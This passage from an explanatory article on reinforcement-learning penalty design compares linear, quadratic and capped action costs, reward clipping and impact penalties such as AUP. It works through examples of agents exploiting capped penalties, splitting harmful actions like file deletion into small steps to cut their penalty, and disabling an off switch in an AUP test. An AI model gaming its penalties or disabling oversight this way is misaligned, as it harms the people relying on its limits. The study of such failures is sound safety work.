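$B(s)$ describes how far each unit of action moves the state, and $\nabla V^*(s)$ is how fast the best achievable return rises as the state moves. Their product is how much one more unit of action raises that return. For a robot with several motors, $w$ and $x$ are lists with one entry per motor.

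The function $c^*$ is the convex conjugate of the cost. It gives the largest profit the agent can make when each unit is worth $w$. The theorem equates the best action with the gradient of this function, which is the rate at which the largest profit grows with $w$. For example, a baker might make the most profit by selling 40 loaves a day. If the price of a loaf rises by a penny, the baker earns 40 pence more. Baking a slightly different number of loaves adds almost nothing, since 40 was already the best choice. The rate at which profit rises with the price is therefore the number of loaves.

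In the quadratic case, the best size is $w/r$, so the largest profit is

$$c^*(w) = w\cdot\frac{w}{r} - \frac{r}{2}\left(\frac{w}{r}\right)^2 = \frac{w^2}{2r}$$

and its gradient is $w/r$, as before. Another way to find the answer is to draw marginal cost against size and read the graph backwards, starting from $w$ and looking up the size at which marginal cost equals it. A steep graph means that the action hardly moves when $w$ changes.

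The theorem assumes that the action enters the dynamics linearly, so that twice the torque has twice the immediate effect on the state, as is true of many robots. It also assumes that the reward separates into a part for the state and a cost for the action, and that this cost is strictly convex, meaning that the marginal cost always rises with the size of the action. A linear cost isn't strictly convex, but the calculation still works almost everywhere. The largest profit is 0 when $w$ is below $k$ and $(w-k)U$ when $w$ is above it, so the gradient is 0 below $k$ and $U$ above it, and does not exist at the corner at $k$. A capped cost isn't convex at all, and the best action can jump even when the cost is quadratic below the cap.

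Lutter and colleagues also use the rule in reverse, choosing the policy they want and deriving the cost that makes it optimal. One of their policies is $\tanh(w)$, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a limit of 1. Its marginal cost is 0.55 at half the limit, 1.47 at 0.9 and 2.65 at 0.99. Because the marginal cost grows without bound as the action approaches 1, the agent gets close to the limit but never reaches it, even though the total cost of an action at the limit would be only 0.69.

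A quadratic cost has no such limit built in. In a single decision with a known $w$, clipping $w/r$ at $U$ gives the right answer. But if the designer calculates the value function without the limit and clips the actions afterwards, $w$ is generally wrong. Lutter and colleagues note that this clipping is optimal only for linear systems. They also advise against raising the quadratic cost until the agent stays within its limits, because the agent then uses too little of its available range.

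A strictly convex cost doesn't guarantee moderate actions either. If $r$ is 0.01 and $U$ is 10, the agent acts at the limit whenever $w$ is above 0.1. As the weight on the $\tanh$ cost shrinks towards zero, the policy likewise approaches full force in one direction or the other.

The worth of an action can also change for reasons unrelated to the cost. In 2021, Lutter and colleagues compared an ordinary policy with a robust one trained against an adversary that disturbed the system. Both policies came from the conjugate formula, but the robust one switched abruptly between its largest actions as soon as the system left its best path. They tested both on a physical Furuta pendulum, which a motor must swing upright by turning a horizontal arm. The robust policy's strong actions, combined with small delays in the control loop, made the arm chatter, and its average reward was −278, against −82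 for the ordinary policy. On a physical cart with a pole, the robust policy did better (−74 against −144), partly because its strong actions overcame the friction that made the cart stick.

### When the reward is wrong

So far, each unit of action has added the same benefit. That is reasonable for a motor command lasting a hundredth of a second, since the state barely changes in that time. But drug doses and large purchases usually bring diminishing returns. Suppose an action of size $x$, from 0 to 10, has a benefit of $4\sqrt{x}$. The first unit adds 4, but going from 9 units to 10 adds only 0.65.

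The marginal benefit is $2/\sqrt{x}$. A linear cost of $x$ has a marginal cost of 1, so the best size is 4. A quadratic cost of $x^2/8$ has a marginal cost of $x/4$, so the best size is again 4. A designer who tested both costs under these conditions would see the agent take actions of the same moderate size and might conclude that the shape made no difference.

If the designer doubles the proxy reward by mistake, the agent trains on $8\sqrt{x}$. With the linear cost, the best size would be 16, which is out of range, so the agent chooses the maximum, 10. With the quadratic cost, it chooses about 6.3.

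More generally, if the proxy reward is $s$ times the true benefit, setting marginal benefit equal to marginal cost gives

$$\text{linear: } x = 4s^2 \qquad\qquad \text{quadratic: } x = 4s^{2/3}$$

up to the limit of 10.

| Error factor $s$ | Size with linear cost | Size with quadratic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.1 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |

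The linear cost magnifies the error and the quadratic cost shrinks it. The same is true when the reward is too small, so the quadratic cost also protects against doing too little. The same table covers mistakes in the penalty weight, because halving the weight has the same effect on the best action as doubling the reward.

The damage from the mistake depends on the true harm. If the true harm is $x^2/8$, the best achievable net benefit is 6. After the doubling, the agent with the quadratic cost still gets 5.0, while the one with the linear cost gets 0.15, about the same as doing nothing. If the true harm is $x$, the best achievable net benefit is 4, and the agents get 3.7 with the quadratic cost and 2.6 with the linear cost. In this example, the quadratic cost limits the loss even when the true harm is linear.

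Some errors in the proxy reward prevent a linear cost from limiting the agent at all. Suppose a bug adds one point per unit of action to the proxy reward, making it $4\sqrt{x} + x$. The bonus exactly cancels the linear cost of $x$, so the agent takes the largest action allowed, however large that is. Under the quadratic cost, the agent stops at about 7, because the marginal cost eventually exceeds any fixed bonus per unit.

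Steeper costs reduce the sensitivity further, though with diminishing gains. If the designer sets each cost so that the best size is 4 when the reward is right, the doubling raises the best size to 8 with an exponent of 1.5, 6.3 with a quadratic cost and 5.3 with a cubic cost. Steeper costs also make the agent respond less to real differences in value, because it can't distinguish a reward that doubled by mistake from a task that really is twice as important.

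### Bang-bang control in trained agents

In engineering, bang-bang control means using only the extreme actions, like a thermostat that runs the heating at full power or not at all. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) investigated why reinforcement learning agents so often behave this way, even when they can choose any action in between.

They derive part of their answer from optimal control, the mathematics of finding the best way to steer a system over time. They let the action $a$ range from −1 to 1, with the sign giving the direction of the push. Without an action cost, the best action is −1 or 1, depending on the sign of the action's worth. With a cost of $|a|$, which control engineers call a minimum-fuel cost, the best action is −1, 0 or 1, and 0 is best whenever the worth of a unit is smaller than its cost. They call this pattern bang-off-bang.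 With a cost of $a^2$, the best action is generally graded. These results extend those in the first table to pushes in both directions.

The derivation assumes continuous time and no randomness, and it doesn't determine what happens in states where an action's worth exactly equals a threshold, so Seyde and colleagues also ran experiments. They took four learning algorithms that normally draw actions from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and replaced it with one that could choose only the minimum or maximum for each motor. On eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots and mechanisms, the restricted agents generally performed about as well as the ordinary ones.

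This was possible because the ordinary agents already used mostly extreme actions, particularly on tasks with no action cost. To check that the restricted agents weren't succeeding only because they explored better, Seyde and colleagues trained new agents to copy a finished Gaussian policy. A copy limited to extreme actions did surprisingly well on every task except Humanoid.

The exceptions fit the theory fairly well. One task, in which a cart must swing a pole up and balance it, includes a quadratic action cost. The Gaussian agent used full force to swing the pole up and almost none to balance it. The rule $w/r$ would produce both phases, since a push is worth a lot during the swing and very little once the pole is upright. The restricted agent could also balance the pole, but it had no small pushes available, so it kept incurring the cost of full-force ones.

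Adding a penalty to tasks that lacked one had mixed results. Seyde and colleagues tried a quadratic action cost, together with a cost on the change between consecutive actions, on a simulated walker and a four-legged robot. The actions became smaller and smoother, as intended, but the gaits were only slightly more robust to faulty sensors and similar disturbances, and the four-legged robot did worse at its original task. A penalty also did not always eliminate extreme actions. On the Humanoid task, which has an action cost, the amount of bang-bang behaviour varied between joints and between training runs.

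They found a more serious problem when rewards were rare. They changed the cart and walker tasks so that the agent earned nothing until it was doing fairly well, and subtracted half the average squared action across the motors. The Gaussian agent and the bang-off-bang agent both stopped moving and earned zero. The bang-bang agent kept exploring, because it could not reduce its cost by moving less, and it solved the tasks. An agent that has never found a reward has no evidence that acting is worth anything, so its estimate of $w$ is 0, and every cost in the first table then makes doing nothing the best choice. The marginal cost of a quadratic penalty is zero when the action is zero, so a fully informed agent would always do something useful, but an agent still in training may never discover a useful action.

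These results come from simulations, usually with four training runs per setting. The simulated bodies smooth out abrupt commands, but real motors wear out, so Seyde and colleagues warn against judging agents meant for real machines by their return alone.

Later work has tried to keep the exploration that extreme actions provide without ending with a rough policy. *Growing Q-Networks* (2024) starts training with only extreme actions and gradually adds finer ones. The coarse actions helped early exploration, especially on tasks with action penalties. The resulting agent improved on a standard continuous agent in a comparison of smoothness and reward under such penalties. Starting from the extremes suited tasks in which actions set accelerations, but worked less well when they set velocities.

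Other researchers penalize changes in the action instead of its size. A quadratic penalty on force is 4 at every step both for an agent that holds a push of 2 and for one that alternates between 2 and −2. A quadratic penalty on the change between actions is 0 for the first agent and 16 for the second. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty of this kind and increases its weight linearly during training, so that the agent learns to earn reward before it learns to move smoothly. The paper reports that this preserves more of the return and gives smoother actions. *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey, 2026) penalizes jerk, the rate at which the action's acceleration changes. In four simulated control tasks, this gave the smoothest behaviour while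 keeping performance competitive. In a building heating and ventilation system, smooth policies reduced equipment switching by 60 per cent.

### Exponents in a cancer-treatment model

In medicine, a designer may have to weigh two harms that both get worse faster as they grow. *A Markov decision process approach to optimizing cancer therapy using multiple modalities* (Maass and Kim, 2017) presents a simple model of this choice. A patient's side effects and tumour each have a level from 0 (none) to 10 (death). In each of three periods, the clinician can choose an aggressive treatment (available only once), a milder one, or surveillance (no treatment).

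The aggressive treatment lowers the tumour by one level with probability 0.7 and raises side effects by one level with probability 0.6. For the milder treatment, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Surveillance lowers side effects with probability 0.6 and lets the tumour grow with probability 0.7. At the end, the patient's condition earns a reward of

$$100 - \frac{50}{10^d}\left(\phi^d + \tau^d\right)$$

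where $\phi$ is the level of side effects, $\tau$ the level of the tumour and $d$ the exponent. The model calculates the best plan exactly, so no agent has to learn it by trial and error.

Maass and Kim calculated plans for exponents of 1.5, 2 and 3, and discussed 1 as the linear limit. At an exponent of 1, each additional level of harm adds 5 points to the penalty, whatever the patient's starting level. At 3, going from level 0 to 1 adds 0.05 points and going from 9 to 10 adds 13.6. As the exponent rises, the plan gives more weight to whichever is closer to killing the patient, the side effects or the tumour. It recommends surveillance for more patients with severe side effects, and the aggressive treatment for more patients with advanced tumours. At 1.5, the treatment for these patients is more like everyone else's.

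The published probabilities are enough to calculate the best choice for an individual patient. The table shows the results for two patients in the final period who have not yet had the aggressive treatment.

| Exponent | Side effects 6, tumour 4 | Side effects 2, tumour 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | milder treatment | milder treatment |
| 1.5 | milder treatment | milder treatment |
| 2 | surveillance | aggressive treatment |
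| 3 | surveillance | aggressive treatment |

For the first patient, the milder treatment has an expected gain of 1 point when the exponent is 1, because $0.6 \times 5 - 0.4 \times 5 = 1$. When the exponent is 3, a smaller tumour adds only 1.85 points and one more level of side effects subtracts 6.35, so the same treatment has an expected loss of 1.4 points. Surveillance has an expected gain of 0.6 points.

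A higher exponent therefore made treatment more cautious for one patient and more aggressive for the other. This happened because Maass and Kim used the same exponent for the tumour and the side effects. Raising it for side effects alone would have been more informative about the shape of a cost term. They also chose the probabilities for illustration and left others to estimate them from clinical data, so the model shows how the exponent changes a plan but not which exponent is right for patients.

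### When a linear cost is right

A linear cost is correct when the true harm is proportional to the size of the action. Spending money is the clearest case, because the tenth pound is worth as much as the first, at least to a buyer with plenty of them. Fuel and electricity bought at a constant price work the same way. The agent should keep buying until the next unit is worth no more than its price. If every unit is worth more than its price, the agent should buy up to the limit.

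A quadratic penalty would make the agent use too much fuel on small jobs and too little on large ones. Suppose the true cost is 1 per litre, but the designer sets the penalty for using $x$ litres to $x^2/8$. The marginal penalty is then 0.5 at 2 litres and 2 at 8 litres, which is half and double the true cost. If a small job has a true benefit of $2\sqrt{x}$, the right amount is 1 litre, but the agent uses 2.5. If a large job has a true benefit of $6\sqrt{x}$, the right amount is 9 litres, but the agent uses 5.2. The agent would also get a smaller total penalty for the same fuel by burning it in several small steps.

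If the price of an action is known and the reward is reliable, a linear cost lets the agent respond fully to differences between jobs. A quadratic cost makes the agent less sensitive to those differences, but it is safer when the reward might be wrong or when harm accelerates with the size of the action, as the toxicity of many drugs does with dose.

Many costs have both a linear and a quadratic part. For example, the electricity a delivery robot uses may have a constant price per unit, while its designer may also worry that the reward for speed is too high. The designer can charge the electricity price as a linear cost and add a quadratic term as a safety margin. In the $4\sqrt{x}$ example, a cost of $x/2 + x^2/16$ again gives a best size of 4. If the reward doubles by mistake, the agent chooses about 7.6, compared with 10 under the purely linear cost and 6.3 under the purely quadratic one.

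## When a capped cost permits extreme actions

Once the penalty for an action has reached its cap, the action can grow further for free. Take the action with a benefit of $4\sqrt{x}$ and a linear cost of $x$, for which the best size is 4, and cap the cost at 5. The agent now maximises

$$4\sqrt{x} - \min(x, 5)$$

| Size | Benefit | Net, no cap | Net, cost capped at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
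| 5 | 8.94 | 3.94 | 3.94 |
| 6 | 9.80 | 3.80 | 4.80 |
| 10 | 12.65 | 2.65 | 7.65 |

The cap has no effect up to size 5. Beyond that, each extra unit adds benefit but no penalty, so the agent's reward is highest at the size limit of 10. If the true harm is $x$, the designer's net benefit falls from 4 to 2.65, while the agent's reward rises from 4 to 7.65.

The capped reward peaks at an action size of 4, dips slightly between 4 and 5, and passes its earlier peak at about 5.06. An agent that learns by making small changes to its actions may settle at 4, because slightly smaller and slightly larger actions both earn less. It would look moderate in a test, even though it could learn to choose 10 under the same reward if it explored more during training.

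### How high the cap must be

Some caps do no harm. Suppose the designer has an acceptable action in mind, with net value $N$ under the uncapped cost, and wants to rule out certain larger actions. A forbidden action with benefit $B(x)$ earns $B(x) - C$ once its cost has reached the cap $C$. The agent prefers the acceptable action if $N$ is greater than this, so the cap must satisfy

$$C > B(x) - N \quad \text{for every forbidden } x$$

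Forbidden actions that cost less than the cap still incur their full cost. In the example, the largest forbidden benefit is 12.65 and $N$ is 4, so the cap must exceed 8.65. With a cap of 9, size 10 yields only 3.65, so the agent stays at 4. If the reward multiplies the cost by $\lambda$, $C$ caps the multiplied cost.

A cap that passes this test can fail it when the limit on the action rises. If the designer raises the limit from 10 to 100, the largest benefit becomes 40 and the cap must exceed 36. Without a cap, the best action size is 4 at either limit. A designer who gives an agent a stronger motor or a larger budget therefore has to check the cap again.

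Mistakes in the reward cause a similar problem. With the quadratic cost $x^2/8$, the acceptable action has a net value of 6, so a cap of 8 exceeds the required 6.65. But if the designer doubles the proxy reward by mistake, an action of size 10 earns 25.3 minus the cap, or 17.3, while the best action below the cap, at about 6.3, earns 15.1. The agent therefore chooses size 10, and the cap has removed the protection against reward errors that the quadratic cost would have provided.

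A cap can also make the agent very sensitive to the penalty weight. If the penalty is $\lambda\min(x,5)$, the best size is about 0.8 when $\lambda$ is 2.2 and 10 when $\lambda$ is 2.1. Without the cap, the same change in the weight would raise the best size from 0.8 to 0.9.

### Rare disasters

Suppose an action has a 1 per cent chance of causing a harm of 100 and otherwise causes none. Without a cap, its expected penalty is $0.01 \times 100 = 1$. Capping the penalty at 5 reduces this to $0.01 \times 5 = 0.05$. If the action saves time worth 0.5, the uncapped agent refuses it and the capped agent takes it. The capped agent would also choose this gamble over a guaranteed harm of 0.1, even though the gamble's expected harm is ten times as large.

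If the designer estimates the expected harm before applying the cap, the penalty for the gamble is the full 1, because 1 is below the cap of 5. This requires a model that gives the probability of the disaster. A penalty based on measured outcomes can only cap each outcome as it happens, and an agent may train for a long time without encountering the disaster.

Caps also conflict with requirements researchers have proposed for impact penalties. TurnTrout once listed several, including that the penalty be proportional to the size of the impact. He thought this helped to cover a requirement from Krakovna and colleagues that the penalty accumulate as more irreversible effects occur. He no longer endorses grading impact measures this way, but the two vases show why it makes sense for penalties to accumulate. If breaking the first vase already incurs the maximum penalty, the agent has no reason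 to spare the second.

### A bounded task and an unbounded penalty

For the reward $u - \mu R$, Armstrong and Levinstein propose a goal $u$ with an upper bound that the AI can get close to fairly easily, and a penalty $R$ with no bound. They want to prevent the AI from accepting a large penalty in exchange for a large gain.

If $u$ runs from 0 to 1, no plan can earn more than 1 point above doing nothing, so the AI rejects any plan for which $\mu R$ exceeds 1. Because $R$ is unbounded, a large enough impact always pushes $\mu R$ above 1, however small $\mu$ is. It also helps if the maximum is easy to approach, because an AI that can get 0.99 from a modest plan can gain at most 0.01 more from a drastic one.

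One of their own measures, the largest difference between two probabilities, breaks this rule because it can't exceed 1. The whole penalty therefore can't exceed $\mu$. By the test above, $\mu$ must be greater than $1 - N$, where $N$ is the net value of the best acceptable plan. If the only acceptable plan is to do nothing, $N$ is 0 and $\mu$ must be greater than 1.

Even that is enough only if the dangerous plan scores the maximum impact. If it scores 0.01, $\mu$ must be greater than 100. Scores can be this low because the measure is based on the change in probability of one complete list of variable values at a time. Suppose the list has ten variables, and each is as unpredictable as a coin toss while the AI is off. There are 1,024 possible lists, each with a probability of about 0.001. If the AI takes complete control of one variable and leaves the others random, half the lists double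 in probability and the rest become impossible. Each list's probability changes by about 0.001, so $R$ is about 0.001, and $\mu$ would have to exceed 1,024 to deter the AI from doing this for a gain of 1. If that variable were the only one on the list, $R$ would be 0.5.

Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of variables, which would make each list far less probable. They note that softer versions of the maximum could also work. One candidate is half the sum of all the differences, which is 0.5 in this example however many coin-toss variables the designer adds. This measure also can't exceed 1, so the designer has to check $\mu$ in the same way.

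The Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, has no upper limit, but it is infinite whenever one distribution rules out something that the other allows. The AI's start signal arrives in every future of one kind and in none of the other, so the divergence is infinite whatever the AI does. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using a bounded divergence instead but leave open whether it would work.

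### The cap inside attainable utility preservation

The AUP penalty acquires a cap when the designer divides it by SCALE. An action that makes all of the auxiliary goals impossible reduces every $Q_i(s,a)$ to zero, so

$$\lambda\,\frac{\text{PENALTY}}{\text{SCALE}} = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |0 - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)} = \lambda$$

Pushing through the vase gave the robot arm a scaled penalty of 0.7. Destroying everything the arm could ever use would give it a scaled penalty of 1, only 43 per cent more. Relative reachability also has a maximum of 1, because it averages losses that each lie between 0 and 1.

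This affects even harmless tasks. In the small simulated worlds that Turner and colleagues used, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, and the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal after that. The net reward for reaching a goal worth 1 is therefore $1 - \lambda$. With their default $\lambda$ of 0.67, the net reward is 0.33, so the agent still pursues the goal. It refuses only if $\lambda$ is above 1. Finishing a job and wrecking a factory carry the same penalty if the agent can do nothing afterwards in either case. A designer who raises $\lambda$ above 1 to stop the agent from wrecking the factory therefore also stops it from finishing the job.

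Two versions of AUP left the off switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1. In that test, the agent can reach the goal only by disabling the switch, so these agents may have left it alone simply because the goal was no longer worth reaching.

The cap applies only to losses. An action that triples every auxiliary value has a scaled penalty of 2, so AUP can penalize a large gain in power more heavily than total destruction.

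In TurnTrout's earlier version, the raw penalty for a single action also lies between 0 and 1, as does the task's utility. Dividing the penalty by a budget of $N$ impact units makes the maximum $1/(N \times \text{ImpactUnit})$. His off-switch example has a budget of 1 and a unit of 0.5, so the maximum is 2. The agent never chooses an action with a scaled penalty above 1, so this setting can rule out the most drastic actions. With a budget of 2, the maximum would be exactly 1, and the guarantee would exclude nothing. For the guarantee to exclude any action with a budget of 1,000, the unit must be smaller than 0.001.

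### Caps in robot training

In robotics, caps often come from default settings. For example, the Humanoid benchmark has a contact cost for external forces on the robot's body, which Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* defines as the squared contact force multiplied by a weight of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, capped at 10. The benchmark's quadratic control cost has no cap, although the limit on each torque keeps it below 0.28 per step.

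The documentation is inconsistent about where the limit applies. The formula applies it to the squared force before the weighting, so the cost could never exceed 0.000005, while the list of settings applies it to the contact cost itself, which could then reach 10. The second reading is more plausible, because the first would make the penalty pointless. A designer who relies on this cost should check the code.

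On the second reading, the cost stops growing once the squared force reaches 20 million. The robot earns 5 points per step for staying upright and 1.25 points for each metre per second of forward speed, so a gentle walk at 1 metre per second earns about 6. To earn as much on a step with the maximum contact cost, the robot would have to move forward at about 9 metres per second. Within a single step, the cap is therefore high enough for ordinary walking, but it could be too low if one violent landing made many later steps faster.

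In the previous version, Humanoid-v4, a bug set the contact penalty to zero at every step. Version 5 restored the penalty with its old defaults.

Training for legged robots often involves a less obvious cap. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a typical reward, a weighted sum of nine terms. The main terms reward the robot for moving at the commanded speed, and others penalize joint torques, joint accelerations, changes in joint targets and collisions. With so many penalties, the total for a step can easily be negative. LeggedGym-Ex, a training framework built on the legged_gym code, has an option to use only positive rewards, and LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config* gives its default as on. The option replaces a negative total with zero. If $r$ is the task reward and is not negative, then

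$$\max(0,\ r - \lambda c) = r - \min(\lambda c,\ r)$$

so a floor under the total is also a cap on the penalty, equal to the task reward for that step. A robot that earns 1 point for its speed can lose at most 1 point for its torques and collisions. A robot that is stuck and earns nothing can thrash about for free.

Within a single step, this cap always passes the test if some acceptable action has a positive total, since every action whose penalties exceed its task reward scores zero. Over two steps, it may fail. Suppose careful walking earns 0.4 per step, or 0.8 in total. A violent leap scores −5 before the cap is applied, but lets the robot earn 1 on the next step. The two steps total −4 without the cap, but 1 with it, because the cap raises the leap's score to zero. The robot therefore prefers leaping to walking when the cap is applied.

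Designers have a good reason for the floor. Without it, an untrained robot fails at the task and is penalized for every clumsy movement, so each step has a negative reward. The robot then learns to fall over at once, because the shortest episode has the highest return. With a floor at zero, falling never gives a higher return than continuing.

*An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) builds the same protection into its reward formula. For each step the robot stays within set bounds, it earns 1 point multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, which falls as the robot uses more energy and torque. The reward is never negative, so the robot has an incentive to survive longer. Wasted energy can reduce the reward by at most 1 point per step.

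### Clipped rewards in Atari games

The best-known cap in reinforcement learning limits gains as well as losses. DQN, an agent that learned to play many Atari video games with the same training settings, clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points. DQN counted this as 1, the same as a 10-point pellet. When most rewards are larger than 1, the agent maximises how often it scores, regardless of how much. Likewise, a loss of 100 points counts the same as a loss of 1.

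Clipping was meant to make learning stable. A neural network learns by adjusting its weights in proportion to its errors, and larger returns produce larger errors. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that doubling all the values a network has to predict quadruples the updates to its lower layers. A step size that works in Pong, where rewards are −1 or 1, could therefore ruin learning in Ms. Pac-Man.

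Their alternative, Pop-Art, keeps the original rewards but rescales the values that the network learns to predict, using a running mean and standard deviation. Whenever the scale changes, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in game points stay the same. The method guarantees a limit on the rescaled values, which always lie between −100 and 100 for a typical averaging rate of 0.0001. The optimiser therefore works with numbers of a manageable size, and a ghost is still worth 160 pellets to the agent. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that they could replace clipping with Pop-Art without lowering overall performance, and that agents sometimes behaved in qualitatively different ways with clipping than without it.

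Agents perform much worse when clipping is removed and nothing replaces it. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained single agents to play all 57 games in a standard set. The IMPALA agent's median score was about 60 per cent of human level with clipping and close to zero without it. With Pop-Art added, it was 110 per cent with clipping and 101 per cent without. So clipping still helped a little on this measure, but most of its benefit came from keeping the numbers in a reasonable range.

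In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) also replaced clipping with Pop-Art, and they replaced several other features designed for Atari. The resulting agent remained competitive on the Atari games. Without further tuning, it did much better than the Atari-specific agent on a separate set of 28 control tasks. Since the two agents differed in several ways, this doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing the clipping.

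### The case for a cap

Results on Atari games give some support for capping penalties. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) reports that reward clipping gave a significantly higher mean score than other scaling methods, although it cautions that the comparison isn't direct. It also describes a game with large negative rewards at every step. Networks normally start with value estimates near zero, which is far too high for this game, and the average estimate could take 500 million frames to become accurate. Once this delay was removed, performance rose sooner and passed human level after 2 billion frames. A large cost at every step can slow learning in a similar way, and a cap would bring the values closer to the network's initial estimates.

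The other argument for a cap is about paralysis early in training, which Seyde and colleagues saw in their cart and walker tasks. A cap limits how much reward an untrained agent loses by taking large, useless actions.

Both problems have other solutions that leave the penalty on extreme actions intact. Pop-Art addresses the first. For the second, the Farama Foundation advises starting with a control-cost weight of 0, which avoids discouraging movement early on. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a robot earns its main reward at the end of an episode but incurs penalties throughout, and these are larger when it walks. Because later penalties count for less, the robot gains by putting off walking. To counter this, the researchers added a separate penalty for stalling. They also rewarded exploration at the start of training and removed this reward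 after a few iterations, so it didn't restrict the final policy.

A cap makes most sense when the measurement is unreliable. If a faulty force sensor occasionally reports a value a million times too high, a cap prevents that reading from dominating the penalty. But the designer should then set the cap just above the largest force the robot can produce.

### Alternatives to a low cap

A designer who wants to keep penalties within a reasonable range can raise the cap, limit the benefit or let the cost grow slowly after a certain point. Some penalties on the length of language models' answers also level off, so their designers face the same choice. The table applies these options to the $4\sqrt{x}$ example. The last column gives the expected penalty for a 1 per cent chance of a harm of 100.

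| Design | Best size, limit 10 | Best size, limit 100 | Penalty for the rare disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear cost, no cap | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Cap of 5 | 10 | 100 | 0.05 |
| Cap of 9 | 4 | 100 | 0.09 |
| Cap of 5, benefit limited to 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.05 |
| Cost grows by 0.5 per unit above size 5 | 10 | 16 | 0.53 |
| Cost grows logarithmically above size 5 | 10 | 100 | 0.20 |

The cap of 9 is above the attainable gain when the limit is 10, but far below it when the limit is 100. This option suits a motor with a fixed maximum torque better than an agent whose powers may grow.

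Limiting the benefit follows Armstrong and Levinstein's rule for $u$, and it keeps the agent at size 4 even with a low cap on the cost. It also protects against an inflated reward. If the designer doubles the proxy reward by mistake but keeps the limit of 8, the agent stops at size 1, for a true net benefit of 3 instead of 4. However, the agent also stops at size 1 when a task really is worth twice as much. It then earns a net benefit of 7, when an action of size 10 would have earned 15.3. The limit also does not help with rare disasters, because the agent will still accept a 1 per cent chance of a harm of 100 for any gain above 0.05.

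The cost that grows by 0.5 per unit keeps more than half of the penalty for the rare disaster. It lets the agent go to 10 in this example, but the agent would stop at 16 even if the designer removed the limit, because each further unit adds more cost than benefit. The logarithmic cost never stops the agent, because the benefit grows like a square root, which is faster. A slowly growing cost limits the agent only if it eventually grows faster than the benefit.

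Atari researchers arrived at a similar compromise for value estimates. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) compresses the values that the network learns to predict, so that large ones shrink a great deal but still differ from one another. In its experiments, Pop-Art did significantly worse than this compression, possibly because the training data contained highly rewarding states from the beginning, before its running averages had adjusted. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), compression became the dominant way of handling unclipped rewards in Atari, and Agent57, the leading agent of the time, used it. Compressing value estimates helps the network learn from large penalties, whereas compressing the cost itself makes those penalties smaller and so changes which action is best.

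## Adding up penalties over many steps

An agent that can spread its work over several steps can often lower its penalty without doing any less. Suppose a task needs a total action size of 8, and the agent can do it all at once or divide it evenly. If the designer applies the cost separately at each step, the totals are:

| Cost per step | One step of 8 | Four steps of 2 | Eight steps of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
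| Quadratic, $x^2/8$ | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Linear, $x$ | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Linear, capped at 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Fixed, 1 per action | 1 | 4 | 8 |

With $n$ equal steps, the quadratic penalty totals $n \times (8/n)^2/8 = 8/n$, which approaches zero as the steps get smaller. The capped penalty is instead lowest for one large action, because anything above 5 adds no further penalty.

Whether an agent should split its work into smaller steps depends on the kind of harm the work does. The heat in a motor's windings grows with the square of the current, so pushing gently for longer heats the motor less than pushing hard for a short time. But an agent that deletes 800 files in eight batches of 100 does as much damage as one that deletes them all at once, and under a quadratic penalty it receives only an eighth of the total penalty.

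The length of a step matters for the same reason. If a robot's control program goes from 50 decisions a second to 100, a motor that holds the same torque for a second is penalized 100 times instead of 50, which has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$. Multiplying each penalty by the duration of the step corrects this. If the penalty depends on an amount, such as metres moved during the step, the designer first divides that amount by the duration to get a speed.

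The scaled AUP penalty also depends on how the agent splits its work into steps, because the designer divides each change by what the agent could achieve at that moment. Suppose the auxiliary values add up to 10 and doing nothing leaves them unchanged. If the agent raises them to 80 in one step, the scaled penalty is $70/10 = 7$. If it doubles them three times, each doubling has a penalty of 1, for a total of 3. For losses, the gradual route has the larger penalty. Going from 10 to 2 has a penalty of 0.8 in one step and about 1.07 in two equal steps. A designer who fears that the agent will gather power slowly should prefer a constant divisor, which gives both routes to 80 the same total.

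### Charging on the running total

To stop an agent from splitting a harmful action, the designer can charge it for the increase in the cost of everything it has done so far. If $X_t$ is the running total after step $t$ and $f$ is the cost function, the penalty at each step is

$$f(X_t) - f(X_{t-1})$$

With $f(X) = X^2/8$, four actions of size 2 have penalties of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. These add up to 8, which is also the penalty for one action of size 8. The total is the same however the agent divides the work, because the intermediate terms cancel.

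This works well only if the agent observes the running total. Otherwise, the same action in what looks like the same state sometimes receives a penalty of 0.5 and sometimes 3.5, and the agent cannot learn what causes the difference.

Many harms fall between these two cases because the effect of an action fades. Suppose a patient's body clears half of a drug each day, and the daily harm is the square of the amount still in the body, divided by 8. One dose of 8 then causes a total harm of about 10.7, and four daily doses of 2 cause about 5.5. Splitting the dose roughly halves the harm, but a quadratic penalty on each dose would fall to a quarter. The designer can instead base the penalty on the amount left in the body. Oralytics similarly bases its penalty on the share of recent occasions on which the app sent a message.

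### Charging for as long as a change lasts

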